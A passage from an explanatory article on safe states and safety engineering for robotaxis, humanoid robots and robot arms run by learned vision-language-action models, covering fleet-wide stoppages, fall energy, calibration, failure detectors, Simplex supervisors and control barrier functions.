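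Some evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond power cuts. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers made five hotline calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos were stranded in traffic after the 2026 Independence Day fireworks. Some of the delayed cars ran out of power and could no longer drive away, so they needed a tow.

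The cars may also have depended on remote staff more than they had to. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off. It quotes Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, who says the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators required one. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. In either case, a car could stop waiting for an answer after a set time and leave the junction for the nearest free kerb, though free kerbs may be scarce in gridlock.

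### A hundred cars at once in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan. In preliminary findings, police said more than 100 had stopped because of a "system malfunction", which they did not explain, and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

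Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers were afraid to get out, but staying in a stationary car on a fast road was also dangerous. Elsewhere in the city, one passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. The fault message included a description of the problem and a promise of help, but no useful advice on what to do if help did not arrive.

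The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco were a common-cause failure across a fleet. Suppose 500 robotaxis each spend 1% of their time stopped by a fault. If the faults are independent, about five cars will be stopped at any moment, and hardly ever more than fifteen. More than a hundred stopped at once points to something the cars share, such as software, a server or a network. In San Francisco, the shared causes were the dark traffic signals and the queue for remote staff.

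A stopped car also does more harm when many others stop at the same time, because they may block the detours around it. The day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo that had frozen in an Austin street blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the ambulance driver reversed out and took another route. If two routes each have an independent 2% chance of being blocked, an ambulance will find both blocked on one trip in 2,500. If a fleet-wide stop raises each chance to 20%, that becomes one trip in 25.

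A test on a single car cannot show that its stop is safe. The designer also has to consider what happens if every car in the district stops at once, on a night when the streets are already full and the hotline is busy. SFMTA similarly proposes that operators write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets and rehearse them with the city. Operators could also make simultaneous stops less likely, for instance by installing new software on a few cars at a time.

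### Moving off with someone underneath

In the best-known robotaxi accident, the car should have stayed still after it stopped. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then moved to pull over with her beneath it. It dragged her 20 feet (about six metres), according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. Cruise lost its permit and, according to Cyprus Mail, eventually ceased operations.

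Pulling over is normally better than blocking a lane, so a rule that favours it is sensible on average. But the rule is safe only if the space around and under the car is clear. In the robot cell, nothing moves after a protective stop until a person outside has checked the area and pressed reset. The Cruise car in effect reset itself just after a collision, when somebody was especially likely to be in the way.

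Failing to stop can also be dangerous. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company had earlier paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. Programming the cars to stop less readily would have helped the ambulance in San Francisco but endangered the road workers.

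### Robots that fall when the power goes

A dynamically stable robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, so cutting its power can make it fall. A Wall Street Journal article published in Mint reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva, of a safety engineering firm, says in the article that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told the newspaper that they know of nobody killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid, but few of these robots have yet worked close to people.

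Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass is at half its height, a fall would release about 129 × 9.81 × 0.9 = 1,140 joules. By comparison, the 12-kilogram arm in the earlier example carries about 11 joules at the highest speed allowed for striking a free hand.

A rigid column of Digit 5's height, leaning 5 degrees and starting from rest, takes about 1.3 seconds to fall to the floor, and its top lands at about 7.3 metres per second. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in that time. In the worst case, where she walks towards the robot as it falls towards her, she could start 3.9 metres away and still be hit. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees, which makes its path harder to predict.

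The designer can choose a gentler ending if enough of the robot still works. The figures below are estimates for a machine of Digit 5's size, not measurements:

| Response | Time | Energy | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop walking and stand | About 0.5 s for one step, then power for as long as it stands | 65 J of motion to absorb | Balance and all the leg joints |
| Crouch or sit | About 0.8 s | 630 J for the joints to absorb | Balance and the leg joints until it is down |
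| Collapse on the spot | About 0.3 s if the legs give no resistance | 630 J, mostly released on landing | Joints that fold the right way |
| Topple | About 1.3 s from a 5-degree lean | 1,140 J | Nothing |

A robot walking at 1 metre per second has to put a foot down ahead of its centre of mass to stop. A simple pendulum model gives how far ahead as v√(h/g), where v is the speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration of gravity, which is about 0.3 metres here. If a box or a worker's leg is in that spot, the robot cannot stop where it is.

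If crouching lowers the robot's centre of mass by half a metre, and the robot speeds up and then slows down at 0.3 g, the crouch takes 2√(0.5 / 2.94), or about 0.8 seconds. In a fall lasting 1.3 seconds, this leaves at most half a second to detect the fault and choose the response. A tumble after the crouch could release 510 joules, less than half the original amount.

A small backup battery can supply enough electricity for this. If the joints draw 2 kilowatts for a second, they use 2,000 joules, or about 0.6 watt-hours. It is harder to guarantee that the sensors, the computer and every leg joint will work for that second, because one of them may be the part that failed.

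The founder of Neura Robotics, a German company, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint in its 80-kilogram humanoid stops responding, the robot is designed to try to recover its balance and, if it cannot, to collapse onto itself like an imploding building. This is much safer for a person two metres away than having the robot topple towards her, but it may be worse for someone kneeling at its feet, because a collapse is faster than a fall and leaves less time to move.

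An emergency stop on a humanoid also needs care, because the person who presses the button may well be standing next to it. A category 0 stop, which cuts motor power immediately, could make the robot fall on them. A category 1 stop, which brings the robot to rest before cutting power, works only if the robot comes to rest sitting or lying down.

Some manufacturers have used inherently safe design to remove the hazard of falling. Dexmate, a Californian company, mounts long arms on a wheeled base and puts the battery and electronics at the bottom, so the robot stays upright without active balancing. The operator of a warehouse with level floors would need a good reason to choose a legged robot instead.

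### How much is known about Digit 5?

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without the barrier its earlier models needed. According to Clubic, the robot uses several sensors to detect a person nearby, then avoids them, stops or sits down. A separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes dangerously close. The robot also signals its movements with lights and sounds.

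All of this comes from Agility, which is about to go public and has an interest in the result. The independent assessment it cites was of the previous model, Digit 4. Agility says Digit 4 was the first humanoid to pass an independent assessment against US workplace safety rules on a customer's production line. Digit 4 worked behind barriers, so that assessment cannot show that Digit 5 is safe without them. Digit 5 still needs CE marking before Agility can sell it in the European Union.

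Agility also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if there were no dangerous failures in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate was below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range for performance level (PL) a. Direct evidence for PL d would require about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Agility's hours also came from earlier models, mostly with nobody in reach. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that humanoids with legs remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

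The robot avoids a person, stops or sits when it is working properly. A buyer would need to know what happens if a knee fails or the battery cuts out with someone a metre away. She would also want to know how long the robot takes to sit with its full load of 22.7 kilograms, and whether it can sit where it is standing, since there may be a worker or a pallet behind it in a narrow aisle.

### A standard due in 2028

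ISO is writing a standard for this kind of machine, ISO 25785-1. According to ZDNet Korea's report on a talk by Carole Franklin, the project was approved in May 2025, and by February 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. They aim to publish around May 2028. Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, called that 36-month schedule fast for a standard.

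The experts could not easily agree on what a humanoid is because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, so they defined the standard's scope by behaviour. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need continuous control to stay upright and may fall if they lose power, including two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines. Behaviour is a better boundary than appearance because a humanoid torso on a broad wheeled base does not need continuous control to stay upright.

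Agility plans early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year, so its first customers may have to judge the robot before the standard exists. Research offers them only partial help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, including falls, while fewer covered standards, which lag behind the technology.

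### Choosing a safe state

A designer can work through the choice in six steps, preferably before building the machine:

1. List everyone the state could affect, including passengers, people close to or under the machine, traffic behind it, and anyone who needs the space.
2. List the states that the machine can still reach with the parts and sensors that work.
3. For each state, estimate who could get hurt and how soon, assuming that it lasts until help actually arrives.
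4. Repeat the estimate with every similar machine nearby doing the same thing at once.
5. Choose the least harmful state, and set a time after which the machine moves to another if nobody responds.
6. Before any movement that follows a stop, require evidence that nobody is in the way.

| Case | Step that changes the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with nobody trapped | None | Stop, and hold the arm up |
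| Waymo at a dark signal | 4 and 5 | Wait briefly for an answer, then cross as at a four-way stop or clear the junction and park |
| Baidu car on the ring road | 3 | Leave the middle lane if the car still can, and otherwise stop, warn traffic and send help |
| Cruise car after the collision | 6 | Stay still until someone has checked under the car |
| Humanoid near a worker, all parts working | 1 | Move away, or sit if there is room |
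| Humanoid with a failed knee | 2 | Try to recover, then collapse on the spot |

The police did not say what failed in Wuhan, so whether stopping was the wrong response depends on the fault. If the malfunction disabled the steering or the sensors, stopping in the lane may have been the only option left, and the remedy is duplicate equipment. If the cars could still drive, the designers chose the wrong response for that road.

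Steps 5 and 6 can also conflict. A time limit gets a waiting car out of an ambulance's path, but the same limit would have sent the Cruise car towards the kerb with a pedestrian underneath. Knowing why the car stopped can resolve most of these conflicts. A car that stopped because its software could not reliably read a traffic light can move on when its time runs out, if its sensors show a clear path. After a collision, or a jolt whose cause the software cannot identify, the car should stay where it is until a person has checked it, even if it blocks the road. That person has to arrive quickly, so the operator needs enough staff on the street as well as on the hotline.

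## Which safety principles carry over to robots run by learned models?

Suppose the factory replaces the loading arm's program, which moves the arm through positions an engineer typed in, with a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A likely choice in 2026 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction such as "load the castings from the pallet" into movements. A VLA may cope with a crooked pallet, but nobody can predict from its parameters, which can number in the billions, what the arm will do when a worker's sleeve hangs in front of the camera.

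The scanner, relays and brakes work the same way when a learned model runs the robot. Kush Varshney, then a researcher at IBM, examined whether the principles behind them also apply to the model. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), he mapped Möller and Hansson's four families of safety principles onto machine learning. He and Homa Alemzadeh then applied the mapping to surgical robots and self-driving cars in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*.

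Varshney's starting point was that training usually minimises a model's average error over m examples:

average error = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

h(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and L measures how far apart they are. Varshney gives several reasons why a low average does not make a model safe. The examples may come from a different setting than the one where the machine works. Even good data leave gaps, where the model's answer depends on its built-in assumptions. A machine in use also meets a limited number of cases, so its own record can be much worse than the average. L usually measures the size of a mistake, not the injury it causes. A person detector that errs on only one image in 10,000 can still be unsafe if all its errors involve people crouching.

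| Family | Varshney's version for a model | A counterpart in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Models that people can read, and inputs with a causal link to the result | A lighter, slower, weaker arm |
| Safety reserves | Training for the worst plausible conditions | A gripper with twice the strength it needs |
| Safe fail | Declining to answer when confidence is low | Brakes that close when the power fails |
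| Procedural safeguards | Audits, open data, and tools that guide non-experts | Locking off the power before clearing a jam |

The measures in the right-hand column work no matter how badly the model performs, while those in the middle column depend on the model or on how well someone understands it.

### Readable models and weak motors

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* describes an IBM model that predicted which employees would resign. The model had learned a pattern caused by contracts that bound the staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed time. This pattern fitted the old data but would not hold in future. The team discovered it because they had insisted on a model made of rules people could read.

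Using a model that people can interpret is hardly an option for a VLA. Even X-VLA, one of the smaller ones, has 900 million parameters. Researchers can produce explanations of a VLA's behaviour afterwards, but Varshney and Alemzadeh reject these as a form of inherently safe design because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses. Choosing causal inputs is also difficult. An analyst can delete a misleading column from a table of employees, but a VLA takes in pixels, which aren't sorted into features that can be removed. If everyone in the training images wore an orange vest, the model may respond to the vest and not to the person. An engineer can add images of people without vests, but only if she anticipates the problem.

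A readable model helps people find hazards, but it is not inherently safe in the engineering sense, which requires the design itself to reduce the harm. A weaker motor, for example, reduces harm even if nobody has found the hazard. A Class I robot under the 2025 standard physically cannot push with more than 50 newtons, so that limit holds after a bad training run, a misread instruction or a software update. A speed limit that exists only in the model's training might not hold in those cases.

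This principle carries over best, but the factory would have to change the job as well as the robot, because the castings are too heavy for a Class I arm. The limits also don't cover objects the robot holds, such as a knife.

### Margins against conditions on a list

For safety reserves, Varshney borrows the form of a safety factor. Let θ stand for a condition that the designer does not know in advance, such as the lighting. For each θ, she compares the model's error with that of the best model for that condition, and then picks the model whose worst ratio is lowest. An invented example with two person detectors shows how this can change the choice:

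| Lighting | Share of the time | Best possible error | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Dim | 8% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Glare | 2% | 4% | 20% | 7% |
| **Average error** | | | **1.5%** | **2.3%** |
| **Worst ratio to the best possible** | | | **5** | **2** |

Ordinary training would favour detector A, which has the lower average. The robust rule favours B, because A misses so many people in glare.

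The method is useful, but it protects only against conditions on the list. The gripper's extra strength also covers causes that nobody listed, such as the new coolant. Detector B has no similar margin against steam, a cracked lens or a worker carrying a mirror. An extra 20 centimetres of separation distance would help in some of those cases without retraining the model.

### Audits of a machine that changes

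Procedural safeguards carry over if they act on the machine. For example, a worker who locks off the power before clearing a jam does not need to know what controls the arm. Audits are harder to carry over. Varshney recommends open-source code because outsiders can inspect it, and open data because a learned system's behaviour depends on its data as much as its code.

At least one safety tool now depends in practice on open data. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) built a failure detector, part of which compares what a robot sees with the data used to adapt its model to the job. A factory that buys a model without those data cannot set up that part.

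Retraining a model can also change how it behaves in situations that nobody meant to alter, whereas replacing a relay with an identical one leaves the safety calculation intact. The factory would therefore have to repeat its tests and reset its alarm thresholds after every update. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* also suggests simulating rare events, such as sensor noise or wrong commands from a novice, to find where a surgical robot needs a safe way to fail. Such tests are easier to repeat than trials on patients, but the simulation has to include the event that matters.

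### When should a robot decline to act?

The machine-learning version of safe fail is abstention, in which a model does not act on its output when its confidence is too low. Varshney calls this the reject option and assumes that a person will then usually take over.

Suppose the model in the cell estimates the probability p that the arm's path is clear. If the arm moves when the path is blocked, the cost is 100. If it stops when the path is clear, the cost is 1. Moving has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p), and stopping has an expected cost of 1 × p. The arm should therefore move only if:

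100 × (1 − p) < p, or p > 100/101

The threshold is about 99%. If a collision is judged 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold rises to about 99.99%. Somebody has to choose this ratio, and the choice is partly ethical because it sets how much production to give up to avoid a given risk of injury.

A model that checks the path every 0.4 seconds makes 72,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. At a 1% error rate, it would make about 720 errors per shift. A stop at performance level (PL) d may fail dangerously at most about once in a million hours. If wrongly judging the path clear always counted as a dangerous failure, the model could make that error at most about once in 9 billion decisions to meet the same limit, and no practical test could demonstrate that. Abstention can reduce how often the arm makes a bad move, but on this evidence it cannot replace the scanner.

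A robot that declines to act must also end up in a safe state, which is harder for a humanoid than for the loading arm. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* points out that even returning to a neutral standing pose can be risky when people are close or the robot is holding something.

### Confidence that does not match the facts

The 99% rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that its answers are right about as often as the confidence figure implies. Suppose the model reports a 99.5% chance of a clear path on 10,000 occasions:

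| Path actually clear | Wrong "clear" answers | Cost of always moving | Cost of always stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% of the time | 50 | 5,000 | 9,950 |
| 97% of the time | 300 | 30,000 | 9,700 |

In both rows, the rule tells the arm to move. In the second, that costs about three times as much as stopping.

To check calibration, an engineer can group past answers by confidence and count how many in each group were right. She can then correct the reported confidence, for example by treating 99.5% as 97%. Higher thresholds require more data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the answers in a group are wrong, she needs about 300 answers with no errors. For a limit of 0.01%, she needs about 30,000.

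A model can pass this check overall and still often be wrong about one kind of scene. Suppose 9,800 of the 10,000 scenes are ordinary, and the model is right about 99.9% of them. In the other 200, a worker may be crouching behind the pallet, and the model is right only 80% of the time. It makes about 10 errors in the ordinary scenes and 40 in the others, so it is right 99.5% of the time overall, as its confidence implies. An engineer would discover the 20% error rate in the pallet scenes only if she counted them separately.

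### Scenes unlike the training data

Calibration on past data gives even less assurance when the scene is new. Many models that sort inputs into two classes, here "clear" and "blocked", in effect draw a boundary between the classes and assign higher confidence to inputs farther from it. Varshney explains that this makes sense where there are plenty of examples on both sides. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position is close to arbitrary, so distance from it means little. A scene unlike anything in the training data can therefore receive a confidence of 99.9% because it lies far from the boundary. Varshney recommends always asking a person to check rare combinations of inputs.

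The robot then needs a separate way to recognise that a scene is unfamiliar. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* works in four steps:

1. After training, an engineer runs the training data for the job through the VLA once and records the numbers that the model produces just before its final layer.
2. She calculates their average and how they vary together.
3. While the robot works, the detector compares the current numbers with that pattern.
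4. If they are too far from it, the detector raises an alarm.

The measure it uses, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for correlations. Suppose two of the numbers usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A scene in which both are one standard deviation above average has a distance of about 1, which is unremarkable. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is about 4.5, although neither number is unusual by itself.

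An unfamiliar scene may set off an alarm even when it is harmless, as when a blue pallet replaces a brown one. A robot can also fail in a scene that looks normal. Seligmann and colleagues therefore added a second check, which uses the fact that a VLA plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and then plans again. The detector compares the old and new plans where they overlap. If they keep differing, the robot is probably in difficulty, much as the Uber car's changing classifications were a sign of trouble in Tempe. Because one change of plan can be harmless, the detector smooths the differences over time, which can delay the alarm.

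### Choosing an alarm threshold

Both checks produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the alarm sounds. Conformal prediction is a common way to do this. In its simplest form, the engineer records n successful runs and notes the highest score in each. She then sorts these scores from low to high and sets the threshold at position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the share of successful runs that may cause a false alarm. With 19 runs and a limit of 20%, k is 16. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order, so there is a 20% chance that it takes one of the top four and exceeds the threshold. The method does not need a formula for how the scores vary, so it avoids the gripper designer's problem of choosing between normal and lognormal curves. However, a limit of 1% requires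 at least 99 runs.

*SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for vision-language-action models (VLAs), uses a threshold that changes during the task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does the same, because scores naturally drift as a task proceeds. It also states that the guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. In practice, the robot has to keep meeting the same kinds of situation. A new pallet, worker or camera angle can break that condition. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies this problem for robots whose camera images, instructions or both differ from those in training.

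A more basic limitation is that this guarantee covers false alarms, which reduce production, but not missed failures, which could hurt someone. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore satisfy it.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that looks for a detector threshold that meets a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of timely detection, with 90% confidence. If it finds none, it reports that the detector cannot meet the targets before the robot starts work. With targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, the method found a threshold in 7 of 14 repetitions of the experiment. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it could not reliably guarantee catching even one failure in ten. These guarantees are weak by the standards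 of machine safety, but a buyer is better off knowing that than relying on a detector with no stated miss rate.

### How well do failure detectors work?

Podolinsky and colleagues trained a small add-on model that uses the internal state of a vision-language-action model (VLA) to estimate whether the robot is about to fail. They used 228 simulated tasks and eight real tabletop tasks performed by a Kinova arm. Another AI model, Gemini, labelled the point in each recording when a failure became apparent. The researchers trained the detector mainly on what came before that point, reasoning that footage of a dropped bowl would teach it to recognise the dropped bowl rather than predict the fall.

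These are average results for the largest set of simulated tasks, using the simple conformal threshold:

| Limit on false alarms | Tasks | Actual false alarms | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Familiar | 9% | 53% |
| 10% | New | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | Familiar | 19% | 73% |
| 20% | New | 37% | 62% |
| 30% | Familiar | 29% | 83% |
| 30% | New | 57% | 77% |

On familiar tasks, false alarms stayed close to the limit on average. On new tasks they nearly doubled, and the detector caught fewer failures. Varshney predicted this effect for regions without training data.

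The results on the real arm were weaker. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20%. Theirs scored 48% on familiar tasks but only 26% on a task left out of training. These figures are rough because there were few successful runs for setting the threshold, but they give little reason to trust the detector with an unfamiliar real task.

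Seligmann and colleagues tested their detector on six real tasks with two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, in about 80 runs per model and task. For one task, the published detection rates are identical for both models, probably by mistake, so the table leaves it out:

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
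| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The detector added at most 3 milliseconds to each planning step and needed no examples of failure, which helps when failures are expensive or dangerous to collect. But its performance varied widely between tasks, and a good result with one model did not carry over to the other. Each threshold came from only 20 successful runs. With the chosen false-alarm limit of 5%, the simple rule above would set the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one odd run could make the detector much less sensitive. Some of the false-alarm rates also rest on very few runs. False alarms can occur only in successful runs, and X-VLA hardly ever succeeded at Stack T.

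The designer of the cell needs to know the warning time in seconds, which is hard to work out from these results. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as timely if it comes at or before the moment of failure, and Seligmann and colleagues measure detection time as a share of the whole run. Her robot arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to stop, so a warning less than 0.4 seconds before a collision comes too late to prevent it. If the detector updates only every 0.4 seconds, as in the main simulation, she may have to allow for that delay as well.

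The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the robot fails. In the main simulated tests, 58% of runs failed, so most alarms were real. If the loading arm fails once in 100 attempts and the detector performs as it did on familiar tasks with a 20% limit, only about 4% of alarms will be real, which could lead workers to start ignoring the alarms.

In these experiments, "failure" means that the robot did not complete its task. The eight real tasks in the study by Podolinsky and colleagues included putting a mushroom on a plate and closing a drawer, and none involved handing anything to a person. Missing the mushroom counts as a failure even if it endangers no one, while an arm that hit a worker as it loaded a casting correctly would count as a success. Seligmann and colleagues warn that a robot working around people cannot rely solely on their detector for safety.

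### Asking for help

A robot that declines to act can also ask a person what to do, and conformal prediction is one way to decide when it should. Suppose a worker says "load the small casting" and there are several on the pallet. The model scores each one, and the controller keeps those that score above a threshold. An engineer has used past instructions to set the threshold so that the controller keeps the right casting 95% of the time. The robot picks up the casting if only one is left, and asks which one the worker meant if there is more than one.

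The method has the same weaknesses as the alarm threshold. It works only while new instructions resemble the old ones, and even when it narrows the choice to a single casting, that casting can be the wrong one.

Asking a person for help also takes time. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* notes that human intervention suits decisions with long time scales, whereas over milliseconds only something like a dead man's switch works. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the 1.21-metre protective separation distance in about three-quarters of a second, so an answer that takes five seconds comes too late to avoid hitting her. A robot can therefore ask which casting to pick, but it can't rely on asking whether an object is a hand. Asking also depends on somebody being free to answer. In San Francisco, many robotaxis asked at once and were left stationary in a queue.

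The detector could also help the robot choose between asking, retrying and stopping. Podolinsky and colleagues trained theirs to also predict the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a wrong destination. On new simulated tasks, the right type was among its three best guesses about 56 to 60% of the time, compared with around 40% for always guessing the most common types. They suggest choosing a response to suit the riskiest of the three. This is sensible, but the right type is missing from the list about 40% of the time, so a designer would still want the robot to stop by default.

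### Harm from a robot that works as designed

A worker asks the arm for a deburring knife, which removes rough edges from castings. The arm finds the knife, carries it slowly and holds it out blade first, and the worker cuts her hand. No part has broken, the speed was below every limit, and a system that checks for task failures detects none.

Such misunderstandings can be common. In Podolinsky and colleagues' data on 1,258 failed simulated runs, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% and chose the wrong destination in another 12%. On the real arm, where the researchers had trained the model for only eight tasks, about 1% of failures involved the wrong object and more than half were bad grasps. The two settings differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a robot with few tasks has fewer chances to misread an instruction.

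The available detectors are poorly suited to catching such errors. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can miss a robot that ignores an instruction, since both its internal state and its plans may look normal. On the Mixer task, where the robot had to choose between similar actions based on a spoken or written instruction, their detector caught only a third of π0.5's failures.

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, has long argued that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed, as well as from broken parts. A cell designer who looks only for component failures will find the welded relay but miss the knife. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers related hazards that arise because the intended function is insufficient, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The Uber car in Tempe is a clear case, because its software made no allowance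 for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, trace such hazards to a gap between what people want a system to do and what its specification covers. They give three causes: the surroundings are too varied to describe completely, the system is complex, and designers hand over decisions that used to rely on human intuition or ethical judgement. The knife involves all three. People offer the handle first without being told, so nobody wrote it into the specification. Rueß and Burton call parts of their paper sketchy and speculative, and it does not measure how often these gaps cause harm. But it explains why a more reliable model is not necessarily safer, since it may present the blade more consistently if the specification doesn't say to offer the handle first.

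A designer could test a robot's judgement with pairs of similar requests, one harmless and one dangerous, such as watering a plant and watering a plant that stands on a power strip. The designer would need to count needless refusals as well as dangerous actions, because otherwise a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score. The designer would also need to observe what the robot does, because a language model may correctly answer that a knife's blade is dangerous while the vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves the arm still presents the knife blade first.

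Removing a hazard is more dependable than relying on the robot's judgement. A factory can keep knives and solvents out of the robot's reach, have the robot put tools on a tray instead of in a person's hand, and limit it to a short list of instructions. This works in a cell that handles castings, but it gives up much of the flexibility that made a vision-language-action (VLA) model attractive. In a home kitchen, the designer can remove far fewer hazards, because the robot has to work with knives and a kettle and around children.

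## Can a separate safety system keep a learned controller within bounds?

Nobody can show that a vision-language-action model will always move the loading arm safely, but the designer can add a simpler system, called a safety supervisor, that can override it. The scanner and relays in the robot cell already form a crude supervisor, because they stop the arm regardless of the model's commands. A more selective supervisor can briefly take over from the model or correct a single command. It still needs accurate information about where people are, and outside a fenced cell that information may have to come from another learned model.

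### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers originally proposed the Simplex architecture as a way to test new, complex controllers safely and to update controllers while a system was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- **A high-performance controller** does the work but has no guarantee of safety. In the cell, this is the learned model.
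- **A safe controller** does little more than halt the machine or carry out other simple, safe operations.
- **A monitor** decides which controller is in charge.

The learned controller has to load castings, but the safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, because it means the safe controller can be simple enough to verify. An engineer can check a short program that brakes the joints and holds them still, but not everything that a model with billions of parameters might do.

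The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for it to recover. Suppose the model is moving the arm at 1.0 metre per second towards a steel post. As before, the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to stop, so it travels 0.25 metres. If the monitor checks the arm's position every 0.05 seconds, the arm can travel another 0.05 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch when the post is still 0.30 metres away. If it waits until 0.20 metres, the arm will hit the post even if the safe controller works correctly. At half the speed, the monitor can wait until the post is about 0.11 metres away.

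The better the designer knows the region from which the safe controller can recover, the more freedom the learned controller can have. If the arm in the cell brakes at 5 metres per second squared when empty and at 2.5 with a casting, it needs 0.10 metres to stop from full speed when empty and 0.20 metres when loaded. A monitor with a single setting must be set for 0.20 metres, so it interrupts the empty arm earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to enlarge the region for mobile robots that follow a path. They calculate it for current conditions while the robot runs, and let the system choose between several safe controllers. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and when the main controller was a model trained to imitate examples.

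The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the model. If it hands control back as soon as the arm re-enters the safe region, the model may repeat the same movement, and the two controllers will keep alternating. Requiring the arm to move further inside the region first, or a person to reset the system, prevents this.

Simplex works best when the machine can stop easily. For a two-legged robot that has to keep its balance, or a robotaxi that needs free space at the kerb, the fallback controller can be almost as hard to verify as the controller it replaces.

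### A speed limit that depends on distance

A control barrier function lets a supervisor correct commands without replacing the controller. It is a formula for how much safety margin remains, and the supervisor blocks any command that would use up the margin too quickly. For an arm moving in a straight line towards a person, the calculation has four steps:

1. Let d be the distance between them and C the smallest distance allowed. The spare distance is h = d − C, and the situation is safe as long as h is not negative.
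2. Require that h shrink no faster than a constant γ times h. In symbols, dh/dt ≥ −γh.
3. If the person stands still and the arm approaches at speed v, the spare distance shrinks at v, so dh/dt = −v.
4. Putting this into the condition gives v ≤ γh.

With γ = 2 per second and 0.3 metres to spare, the arm may move at up to 0.6 metres per second. With 0.1 metres to spare, the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and with nothing to spare it is zero. An arm that started with 0.3 metres to spare and always moved at the limit would have about 4 centimetres left after one second and half a centimetre after two. In theory, it would never use up the margin.

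A larger γ lets the arm approach faster but requires it to brake harder. An arm that follows the limit slows down at γv, which is 1.2 metres per second squared at the start of this example. With γ = 10, it could move at 0.6 metres per second with only 6 centimetres to spare, but it would have to brake at 6 metres per second squared. The arm in the cell can brake at only about 3.3 metres per second squared. The one-dimensional formula assumes the arm can change speed as required, so a designer has to choose γ to suit the brakes or use a formula that includes them.

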